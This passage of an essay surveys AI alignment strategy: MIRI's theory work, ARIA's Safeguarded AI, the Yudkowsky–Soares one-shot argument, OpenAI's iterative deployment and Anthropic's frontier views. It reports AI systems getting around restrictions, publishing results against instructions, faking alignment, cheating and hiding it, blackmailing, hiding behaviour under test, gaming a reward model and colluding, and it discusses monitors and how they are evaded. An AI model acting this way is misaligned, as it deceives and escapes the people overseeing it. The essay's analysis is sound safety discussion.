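MIRI's programme started from ideal reasoners instead of human ones. On its home page in January 2021, MIRI described its work as "foundational mathematical research" to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and is separate from the world it acts on. Neither assumption holds for a real machine, and MIRI's researchers wanted definitions that would still make sense without them.

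One of the papers listed there, *Logical Induction*, is about reasoning with consequences that nobody has worked out yet. A reasoner that has not computed some very distant digit of π should presumably give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%, although logic has already fixed the answer. The paper treats such probabilities as prices. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every mathematical statement, and traders can buy a share that pays 1 if the statement proves true. If the prices fail to reflect a pattern that a reasonably fast trading program can detect, that program can keep making money. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such program can make unlimited profit from its prices while risking only a limited loss. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this definition, and proves that it learns patterns like the one in the digits of π. The algorithm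 shows that such reasoning is possible in principle, but it is far too slow for practical use.

Another paper, *Embedded Agency*, sets out problems for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. For example, the agent cannot hold a complete model of a world that includes itself, and it may have to decide whether to trust a successor smarter than it is.

Neither paper would help a company predict what its next language model will do, and MIRI gave the harshest judgement on progress. In December 2020 Soares wrote, in a passage MIRI later quoted, that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". That push was separate from the work on ideal agents, which continued. But in its strategy update, MIRI (2024) called it very unlikely that any alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and gave policy and communications priority over research. That June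 it parted with its agent foundations team. A staff member explained in the discussion under that month's newsletter (MIRI, 2024) that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in the team's line of research to keep supporting it.

In the same discussion, one defender replied that the theory might prove critical, and wanted it ready for when AI systems could help with research. Another asked what good a pause in AI development, which MIRI now campaigned for, would do if nobody used it to work on such problems. MIRI's results are also only a small test of whether theory can lead, because just a handful of people worked on them for about a decade.

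Money has been short since the split. Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had found no funding more than a month after losing his job. A new network had applied for funding on behalf of several former members but got relatively little, and it still looked as though researchers would have to apply separately. MIRI went further in its new direction, and in September 2025 Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published a book arguing for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

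### Proofs about what AI produces

Safeguarded AI, a better-funded attempt, does not rely on a theory of minds. It is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, and has been running since mid-2024. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It would come with numerical safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

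To give such a guarantee, people need a mathematical model of the part of the world where the system will act. They also need a specification, which says what behaviour is acceptable, for instance that the probability of a harmful outcome stays below some bound. Then someone has to prove that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. Suppose a neural network controls a power grid, and engineers want to know that the grid will settle down after a disturbance. They can look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is lowest when the grid is in its steady state and falls at every step until it gets there:

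V(next state) < V(present state)

If such a function exists, the grid must return to its steady state. Finding one can be extremely hard, but checking a proposed one is much easier. A powerful AI can therefore search for the function, and people need to trust only the small program that checks it.

This approach has a track record in software. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, cites an American military research project called HACMS. She reports that its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The work of proving things has grown faster than the systems themselves, but she expects AI to change that.

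The weak point is the model of the world. A proof establishes only that nothing goes wrong in the model, and the model can be wrong, as it was for Bravo's designers. Software suits this treatment because people designed the machine it runs on and know its rules. Nobody has comparable rules for a hospital or for a person who asks a chatbot for advice, and nobody can list in advance everything that would count as harm there. Ammann acknowledges that trust then depends on the specifications and assumptions, and she wants better tools for people to examine them. She also proposes monitors that check whether the world still behaves like the model while a system runs, and some designs include a backup controller.

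The programme has changed course, for reasons that have little to do with its mathematics. David Dalrymple, then its director, dropped a planned machine-learning team. ARIA had set aside £18 million for the team, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA also cancelled a second round of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. By May 2026, Ammann also considered timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely.

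The programme runs until the end of 2027, and most of the effort now goes into an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write software and prove it correct. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall. He also hopes that AI companies will train their models to write and prove software in this way, since a system cannot satisfy a proof checker by handling only the cases in a test. If that works, progress made by trial and error would make proofs easier to produce. However, the guarantees would cover the software that AI systems write, while the general-purpose systems themselves would remain as unpredictable as before. One of Ammann's open questions is whether alignment methods will keep working as those systems become more capable, because the amount of useful proving they can do depends on their reliability.

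## The view that AI is too dangerous for trial and error

Soares wants a science of artificial minds, but he does not expect AI researchers to get one the way other fields did. He and Yudkowsky explain why in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its eleventh chapter, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, they make the same charge as Rahimi but draw a much harsher conclusion. They agree with LeCun that engineering fields usually mature through trial and error. Early submarines often crashed, flooded or exploded, and modern military submarines rarely implode, partly because people learned from those accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could learn to align AI in the same way if they could survive the accidents.

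They argue that the field of AI alignment is immature, and that in an immature field every plan on offer may fail, however many there are. Because a single failure with a superintelligence is final, they say, the field cannot mature through a series of failures, as it normally would. If this is right, LeCun's precedents offer little reassurance, because the people who built steam engines and aeroplanes could fail and try again.

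### Bostrom on risks without a second chance

The idea that some technologies rule out trial and error is older than present AI systems. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described existential risks as dangers that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. With these, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People learned to cope with dangerous animals, epidemics, car accidents and industrial disasters by living through many of them, but they have to foresee an existential disaster and pay for prevention before one has ever happened.

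Bostrom's first man-made example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people had worried might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know this was physically impossible, but he counts it as a risk at the time because people have to decide based on what they know. He also lists a badly programmed superintelligence. If someone told it to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

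His claim is plainly true of an existential disaster itself, but it doesn't follow that smaller errors beforehand teach nothing, and he does not discuss how much they teach. The atomic bomb also differs from AI, because its designers had a theory of nuclear reactions and could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn.

### Alchemists with six plans

In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine alchemists in the year 1100 with half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold. None would have worked. Experts can now turn tiny amounts of lead into gold, but they use atomic physics that nobody knew in 1100. A doctor who believed in the four humours had no chance of curing rabies, whatever he tried.

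Six plans sound more reassuring than one, and they would be if they failed independently. If each had a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%

But plans that all lack the same piece of knowledge fail together, so the other five add almost nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people in an immature field tend to measure their systems' outputs, because that is far easier than working out which measurements should worry them. In a mature field, researchers would have competing theories of exactly what changes as an AI gets a little smarter and compare them with data.

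They apply this to actual plans in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. Elon Musk hoped that his company xAI could make AI safe by making it seek the truth. When the company told its chatbot Grok not to avoid well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that he could not fix this by changing the instructions, because the problem lay deeper in the model. LeCun's plan is to make AI submissive, which Yudkowsky and Soares find too vague to criticise in detail. They point out that LeCun said in 2023 that nobody would give systems this hard to control the power to act on their own, or let them do whatever they want on the internet, but companies now sell such systems as agents.

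AI developers have had more success than the alchemists, however. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that language models became dramatically easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5. OpenAI released these models, watched for problems and corrected them in later versions. The three have an interest in the matter because they founded Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. But anyone who has used both an early and a recent model can confirm that the recent one follows instructions better.

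Yudkowsky replies in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that medieval alchemists also had many recipes that worked, but did not know why they worked or which new ones would. He offers metallurgy as a more polite comparison, since metallurgists before the twentieth century mixed and heated alloys and recorded the results without being able to predict their crystal structure. He would accept this comparison for a researcher who tries out recipes on language models and claims nothing about superintelligence. This concedes quite a lot, because metallurgists made useful progress without a theory. But however many good recipes they had, they still had to try a new one to find out what it would do.

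Another critic of the book prefers to compare AI developers to a government that wants an army which will never stage a coup. The reasons soldiers sometimes disobey are not very mysterious, and the government can run many tests that give moderately good evidence that they will usually obey. The main difficulty is verifying that they will also obey in situations unlike the tests. A defender of the book answered that a loyal army has to know when to refuse an illegal order and when to listen to the courts instead of its commander, and that anyone who could reliably get an AI to do that would already have solved alignment. A third person replied that people might need much less, perhaps only a few constraints that do not conflict too much with an AI's own interests.

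The army comparison explains why training works as well as it does better than the alchemy comparison does. But governments learned why armies rebel from many coups, and after each one people in other countries could still study what had happened. So the comparison relies on the trial and error that Yudkowsky and Soares think is unavailable for superintelligence.

### The *Titan* submersible

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against the hope that developers could do without a theory by monitoring their systems closely and stopping when something looks wrong. Its example is the *Titan*, a submersible that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, two and a half miles down. OceanGate built the hull from carbon fibre and admitted that it might fail eventually, but relied on acoustic sensors and strain gauges to give warning.

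In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, told senior managers that repeated dives could damage the hull, and that monitoring was not enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds. He refused to authorise tests with people on board until someone had scanned the hull for flaws. The company fired him. Two months later, industry experts and oceanographers warned OceanGate in a letter that its experiments could end in disaster.

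On 15 July 2022, passengers on OceanGate's submersible *Titan* heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges then showed a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency, and the *Titan* made a few more deep dives without trouble. On 18 June 2023 it imploded because the stress of many dives had pulled the layers of its hull apart. Everyone aboard died, including OceanGate's co-founder Stockton Rush.

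Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that measurements are of little use to people who don't know which ones indicate danger. In laboratory experiments, for example, researchers can sometimes get AI systems to try to kill their operators. Nobody can tell how much of this behaviour is the system playing an AI in a story and how much is strategic planning. A system that can recognise a test may also stop showing the behaviour while people are watching, and they would then lose the warning while the system was still dangerous.

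The story only partly supports their conclusion. Lochridge and the letter writers knew enough to foresee the failure, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that engineers had correctly guessed the technical problems in advance. OceanGate could also have used a simple rule, such as no more dives after a permanent change in strain until someone finds the cause. That rule needs no theory of carbon fibre, and it would have saved five lives. So the *Titan* is better evidence that managers ignore warnings than that warnings are useless without a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares also complain that AI companies have not meaningfully reacted to the warnings they already have. If the companies adopted a similar rule, they would have to stop now, as the book asks, because they cannot explain much of what they have observed.

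The two cases also differ in what people could learn afterwards. Investigators examined the wreckage of the *Titan* and found out why it failed. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if a superintelligence killed everyone and time then somehow went back a week, experts would still not know what the system had been thinking.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky set out the idea of a first critical try in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In his examples, a system reaches the dangerous level once it can design molecular machines and pay someone over the internet to put them together, or once it can build something smarter than itself on computers it has hacked. People can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems before that point, but they cannot correct a sufficiently bad mistake after it. He does not claim that alignment is impossible in principle, and he thinks people would find out within a hundred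 years which ideas work if they could go back four years every time an AI destroyed everything.

In *Irretrievability* he illustrates the problem with spacecraft, which can fail even though their engineers know the physics and test thoroughly. The Mars Observer cost $813 million and lost contact with Earth in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can test a probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they have no way to keep it weightless there for eleven months.

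Engineers could correct mistakes in the Viking 1 lander, which reached Mars in the 1970s, by sending it new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and nobody could contact the lander again. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning to anyone who plans to correct an AI after switching it on, because the fault may be in the part that accepts corrections.

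However, Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before it was lost. Yudkowsky himself says that good engineers land more probes than they lose, so having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. He also uses the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German troops bypassed in 1940. A commenter pointed out that the German attack was also a single attempt, and it succeeded.

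Yudkowsky answers that good engineers only attempt things that should work according to known science. If someone asked an aerospace engineer for a contagious virus that stops people ageing, the engineer would refuse, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would look like. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is more like the virus than the probe. His argument needs both the premise that the technology is immature and the premise that people wouldn't survive failing at it. People can succeed at a mature technology on the first try, and they can fail repeatedly at an immature one if they survive the failures.

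Some critics have taken Yudkowsky to mean that people can learn nothing beforehand. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, one participant quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had accused him of switching between the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try and the claim that earlier experiments can teach nothing about it. Yudkowsky denies the second claim, and says he never thought people could get everything right by pure theory. One defender says the question is whether people can learn enough, not whether they can learn anything. Sam Marks, another researcher, replies that he expects work with weaker systems to lower the risk substantially, and that Yudkowsky rarely engages with the best reasons for thinking so. Both sides accept that there will be critical tries, but disagree about how much people can learn before them.

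Another participant distinguished critical tries from deadlines. A try is critical only if making it is likely to prevent any further tries. An asteroid heading for Earth sets a deadline, but people might have time to send a second mission if the first one fails. Building a superintelligence would be a critical try if the superintelligence could stop people from building another one.

Whether it could is disputed. Jakub Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, that intelligence is not the same as power. He suggests that AI companies could guard their systems' weights better, biological laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could check everything a more capable system writes for signs of malice. There may also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, some of which might oppose a hostile superintelligence.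 Kraus also doubts that there will be a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough to be fatal.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI agents nobody knows how to steer could make a deal among themselves that leaves people out. Yudkowsky rightly adds that if people rely on AIs to keep each other in check, that arrangement has to work the first time as well. But Kraus's other measures could still let people survive some failures and learn from them. The premise that one failure is final is therefore better supported for a superintelligence that already has wide access to the world than for the first system that is somewhat smarter than people.

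### Soares's three obstacles

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares doubts that a worldwide halt would give theorists the time they need. His first obstacle is that even a successful science of AI could bring the danger closer, which is a problem for people who want theory to lead as well as for those who want experiment first. He expects that anyone who saw in detail how a language model works would find a mess of coincidences and makeshift solutions. Sorting out the mess would help people aim the system, but it would also show them what limits its performance. He guesses that the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in alignment, and that someone nearby would use the new capabilities.

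This is a guess, as he says, and there is little evidence for the order of events. OpenAI's sparse networks are easier to understand but less capable, so understanding does not always come with more capability. But nobody knows what researchers will be able to do with what they learn from these networks.

Soares's second obstacle would arise if governments did stop AI development and officials had to decide who may continue. He thinks they could not tell which proposed solutions, if any, were real. One company would report how rarely its AI says bad words, another would have tests showing that its system cannot deceive people yet, and a third would set AIs to inform on each other. He thinks officials would also find it hard to keep refusing everyone, especially since the people who want to race ahead have money, power and status.

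The same difficulty arises when companies want AI to do alignment research. OpenAI once had a team for this, and Pachocki still hopes for help from more powerful AI. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that an AI able to solve the problem would be smart enough to be dangerous, and that people "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. Developers could reject proposals until they found one with no apparent flaw, but it might still have a flaw too complicated for them to find.

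Kraus calls this claim rather bold. He thinks it is hard to rule out that near-future systems will be capable enough to offer useful ideas and aligned enough not to murder anyone. In some fields, people can check an answer they could never have found, such as the functions engineers use to prove that a power grid is stable. But in those cases they know exactly what conditions the answer has to satisfy. Nobody has written down such conditions for alignment, so Kraus's hope is best founded for the parts of the problem that researchers can state precisely.

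The third obstacle would remain even if researchers had a good theory. Soares imagines a country that wants to make a man named Bob its dictator and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his behavior is weak evidence of what he will do once he can order the army to intimidate parliament. With a theory of minds, researchers could try to predict what state an AI would be in if it really had such an option, and then imitate that state in the laboratory. But they would be depending on a new theory that nobody had tested on an AI that really had the option.

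A comment on the essay gives an example of trial and error that worked. The commenter had used one language model to train another. The first model judged text by answering yes or no, and the second learned to write text that got a yes. But the word "yes" in a text made the first model more likely to answer yes. The second model first became more agreeable, then began every sentence with an affirmation, and finally wrote nothing but "yes". The standard safeguard, a penalty for differing too much from the original model, did not prevent this. The commenter found that averaging the weights of the trained model with those of the original removed more of the fault than of the useful training.

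People can therefore find and repair a misdirected goal without a full theory, at least when the system is harmless. The commenter, like Soares, did not think this repair would work for a superintelligence, because people would first have to create the misaligned system and then turn it off.

Soares recommends stopping entirely rather than pausing for alignment research. He would look for other routes to a good future, such as uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. The commenter objected that nobody could fully analyse an uploaded mind either, so Soares should distrust it for the same reason. Soares had already written that uploading is dangerous too. He expects its dangers to be easier to overcome, though he gives no argument for this in the essay.

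### Enough to study already

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the weak claim, that people have to experiment with some working systems, but in *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?* they reject the strong claim. They write that it made somewhat more sense in 2015 to say that researchers needed AI systems to study, but now there are plenty. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened users, and nobody knows exactly why. Other systems have flattered people excessively, cheated and tried to hide it, pretended to be aligned, or used blackmail in experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares think such cases could keep researchers busy for decades, and they tell any executive who built AI only so that people could study it that the job is done and "you can stop pushing." They want researchers to study the systems that exist and look for a different way of building new ones, but not to return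 to the hand-written programs of Newell and Simon's time, which they also consider misguided.

There is clearly enough unexplained behaviour to study, but it may not be the right behaviour. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that many problems of superintelligence will not appear in systems weak enough to be safe. If so, decades of work on present models might also miss them, which is a difficulty for the book. Pachocki could add that chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with newer models, so people who had stopped in 2015 would never have discovered it.

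These points show that a more capable system can reveal something new, but not that researchers need one next, when they cannot yet explain the systems they have. If the worst problems appear only in systems that are already dangerous, no series of safe experiments will reveal them. Researchers would then have to predict those problems from a theory, which they could start developing by studying existing models.

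### Whether anyone can test the argument

Barnett and colleagues complain more generally that nothing could count against the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AIs trained by present methods will have alien goals. They cite cases such as Grok's antisemitism, a model that regularly cheated at programming, and models that chose to kill a person in an invented scenario. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do all these things too, and that such cases are rare. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness very weak evidence against their prediction, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss a coworker's kindness in the same way, since bringing cookies to the office could be a plot to poison everyone.

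Defenders of the book have answered that some arguments about the future must rest on logic. If a behaviour would appear only in very capable systems, its absence from weaker ones proves little. One defender also thought it didn't matter whether an AI's goals are alien, since a single human with superhuman intelligence and selfish aims would be dangerous enough. The comparison with the coworker also has a weakness, because people trust coworkers based on knowing a great deal about how humans behave, including humans with power over others. They have no such experience with AI systems that could overpower them.

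Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for predictions about present systems, because a theory that fits both friendly and hostile chatbots gains no support from either. But their view that developers can keep making AI safer by correcting each version has been tested only on systems that people could switch off. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents' training failed to carry over to a new setting, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But people survived and could study what had happened, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, so the attack does not show which view is right.

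## The view that experiments can be kept small enough to recover from

The companies that build the most capable AI systems hope to keep all their failures small enough to survive and learn from, as people did with the attack on Hugging Face. They agree with LeCun that they have to learn by building, but they also accept that a large enough mistake could be impossible to recover from. So they propose to advance in small steps and repair whatever goes wrong at each step before taking the next.

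### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, explains the reasoning behind this view. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do all mental work at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers could learn little about AGI from earlier systems, and could at most practise by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects the first AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If each system resembles the one before it, developers can learn from the current one how to make the next one safe.

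This view is the argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and using observed failures to make later ones safer. OpenAI thinks laboratory experiments are not enough, because some dangers appear only when people use a system in the real world. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. On this view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI qualifies this view by calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expects that some future model may be too risky for an ordinary release. It might then give access only to trusted users, or release a tool the model made but not the model itself. It also layers safeguards so that an accident would happen only if all of them failed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, doubts that this helps much in a crisis, because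 the skills that get a system past one safeguard would mostly get it past the others. He would count four extra layers as at most one extra chance to stop the system.

The doctrine depends on the steps being small. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, says in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. Some of OpenAI's systems could differ a lot from their predecessors. Mowshowitz thinks there have already been several such jumps, and his candidates include GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering.

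OpenAI and its critics could both be right, because a steady gain in ability can produce a sudden change in behaviour. For example, each system in a series might be slightly better than the last at finding faults in software, and each might run inside a container with one well-hidden fault. For years no system would find the fault, and then one would, even though ability had grown no faster than usual that year.

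Mowshowitz still supports iterative deployment for now, provided developers use it "in part to figure out when to stop". He thinks a company can be bolder when it keeps control of the model, because it has better options if something goes wrong. A company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. Whether people can recover from an experiment therefore depends on how the developer releases the system as well as on how capable it is.

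### The quarrel over GPT-2

OpenAI illustrates its former belief with GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld in 2019. Miles Brundage, who worked there at the time and later led its policy research, praised most of the 2025 document but accused OpenAI of rewriting this part of its history. In his view, the release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. Nolan reports him saying that OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts thanked it for its caution. He denied that OpenAI did any of this because it expected AGI to arrive suddenly.

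OpenAI says it held the model back over "concerns about malicious applications", which supports him because people can worry about misuse whether progress is smooth or sudden. The order of events supports him too, since OpenAI first demonstrated the model to a few news outlets, then released a partial version, and published the full model months later. The feared misuse did not follow, but Mowshowitz points out that nobody knew this beforehand, and that developers release a model in stages to find out whether it is harmless while they can still turn it off.

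Brundage worried about the burden of proof. If a company remembers its past caution as a mistake, it may demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it holds back another model, and otherwise "just keep shipping". A developer could release a system unless there is evidence of danger, or hold it back until there is evidence of safety. These two rules lead to much the same decision when there is plenty of evidence, but they differ when a system is new and poorly understood, as the most capable models usually are. Under the first rule, a developer can go on to the next release without having learned anything from the last one.

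### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI gave its own example of the method in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. Some of its employees had been using a new model that could work on a problem for a very long time without help and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI had tested the model before letting them use it, but the tests did not show how it would behave over such long stretches of work.

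Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes got around it. In some cases each action looked acceptable on its own, but the sequence led to a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the new model to remember them. It built a monitor that checks the whole task, rather than one action at a time as older safeguards did, and can halt the work until the user has looked at it. It also let users see more of what the model was doing. Then it re-ran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It gave some employees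 access again and reported no serious evasion in the weeks that followed.

Nobody had predicted these failures from a theory, and OpenAI found them while few people were using the model and the company could still switch it off. This is good evidence that the method can work. The evidence that the repair will last is weaker, because OpenAI tested the safeguards on situations it already knew about, graded the results itself and published no figures. OpenAI also notes that the model does not always repeat its misbehaviour when someone re-runs a situation, so some of the improvement could be luck.

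The recovery was not quite complete, either. In one case the model published a result outside the company after OpenAI had told it to share the result only internally. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but outsiders had already built on it. This did no harm, since the result was a better way of training a small language model. If the information had been dangerous, withdrawing it would have been too late. The Hugging Face attack happened the same month, so what OpenAI learned from this model had not made all its experiments safe.

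Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises OpenAI for pausing and for reporting the failures candidly. He thinks iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, which here is that the model will break its instructions to finish its task. If they keep patching one symptom after another, he writes, they are "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI seems to have done some of each. Teaching the model to remember its instructions addresses one cause of the failures, but the monitor catches some of the results without changing the model's tendencies, and a more capable model might get past it.

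OpenAI has since extended the idea of small steps to the time before release. Its statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public, with a safety review before each new stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies most on isolating and monitoring the model. It now thinks developers should train such models without live access to the internet. The 2025 document had mainly discussed what people learn by deploying a model, but by late 2026 OpenAI was also treating training as an experiment that could go wrong.

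### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI that builds the Claude models, makes the case for experiment more carefully in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) by separating the weak claim from the strong one. It first argues that researchers rarely make rapid progress without close contact with what they are studying. There are so many possible systems, failures and remedies that someone who only theorises can easily focus on problems that never arise and miss others that do.

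Anthropic concedes that this alone does not show that anyone needs the most capable models, since small ones might be enough, but it gives four reasons to think they are not. The most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges between them. Researchers also need to see how their methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on them can provide convincing evidence of the danger.

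The last reason is the most distinctive because it gives people who fear AI a motive to build it. Anthropic itself acknowledges a difficulty with this reason. It considers three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but people can prevent it with enough work. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than humans, so nobody should build one. Anthropic warns that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

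How much a series of safe steps can teach depends on how far this is true. Suppose every step goes well in the optimistic scenario, and each has an 80% chance of going well in the pessimistic one. After n steps that all went well,

new odds of the optimistic scenario = old odds × (1 ÷ 0.8)ⁿ

Ten good steps make the odds against the pessimistic scenario about nine times better. But if the danger stays hidden until the end, every early step goes well in that scenario too. The chance of a good step there is then 1 instead of 0.8, and even a hundred good steps leave the odds unchanged. Small steps teach people about a danger only if some sign of it appears while the systems are still weak. Anthropic concludes that it should act as though it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence otherwise.

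Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now puts more weight on having time for alignment work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he thinks it made little sense to slow down in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would use the time to run the companies' operations better, work on alignment, understand the inner workings of models and test them.

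Yudkowsky and Soares also think researchers already have plenty to study, but they conclude that development should stop. If there really is an almost endless amount to study already, Anthropic has a weaker case for building the next model soon.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. He says people once imagined building AI as a roll of the dice, with a fixed chance of disaster. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants developers to slow down enough to steer safely.

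Anthropic CEO Amodei has proposed that companies be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. He compares the wait to a reactor's control rod, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four rounds of improvement a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. Anthropic itself will begin with a 14-day wait, which would allow about 26 rounds, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

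The comparison with a reactor only partly fits, because AI developers have no number like Fermi's k to watch. A waiting period also limits how often developers take a step, but not how large each step is. Another of Amodei's proposals addresses size by requiring companies to meet safety thresholds before they develop their models further. This works only if someone knows which measurements indicate safety.

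### Steps in the dark

A writer on alignment argued in a 2026 essay that every technical plan for aligning a superintelligence involves a step into the dark. Safety work on present systems functions as a normal science because researchers can test their ideas and revise them, which they cannot do with a superintelligence. Since they also cannot measure progress towards aligning one, their colleagues' opinions decide what counts as good work. For example, researchers disagree about whether the success of training on people's ratings is a good sign or a dangerous distraction, and no experiment available today can settle it. Some people call the field pre-paradigmatic, but the essayist thinks even this is too hopeful because the conditions for forming a paradigm do not exist yet.

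This applies to theory as much as to experiment. Someone who reasons about ideal agents has learned about the world from observations, none of which included a superintelligence. Like Soares, the essayist points to the limits of Newton's theory, citing a small shift in Mercury's orbit that only Einstein's theory could explain.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote that the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly worlds where people could not find and fix problems as they went. The essayist agrees, but objects to treating the chance to correct mistakes as a fact that people can only discover, because they can also change it.

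Some of the essay's proposals would make lessons from one system more likely to hold for the next. Researchers would develop theories that predict what happens when a system gains a particular ability, and test them against existing models. The essayist does not expect anything as compact as a law of physics, but wants people to build a record of good predictions. The essayist also wants them to measure the effects of AI continuously and in many ways, since any one measure misses something.

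Other measures would reduce how far the lessons have to generalise from one model to the next. Developers would test only models slightly more powerful than the previous ones. Ideally, they would not train a new model until they could show that the current one was adequately aligned and explain why. Governments would ban any plan that could lead to a very fast rise in capability. People would also prepare for failures by having weaker but trusted AI systems monitor the stronger ones, and by improving cybersecurity, defences against pandemics and backups for critical systems. Developing AI as slowly as possible would help with all of this.

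Requiring developers to explain why a model is aligned is much stricter than current practice. OpenAI could hardly do so without the theory of generalisation that Pachocki says is missing, so its frontier work would have to wait until it could. Developers also have difficulty knowing whether a model is only slightly more powerful than the last. OpenAI's long-running model may have been a modest advance by many measures, but it behaved differently enough that the tests missed what mattered.

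A reader of the essay suggested shortening the distance further by putting systems into simulations of the situations and choices they would face once they were more powerful. The essayist thought this well worth trying, but worried that models are getting good at recognising simulations. The essayist doesn't claim that these measures would make superintelligence safe, and thinks the only truly safe plan is not to build it.

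### Whether competition allows small steps

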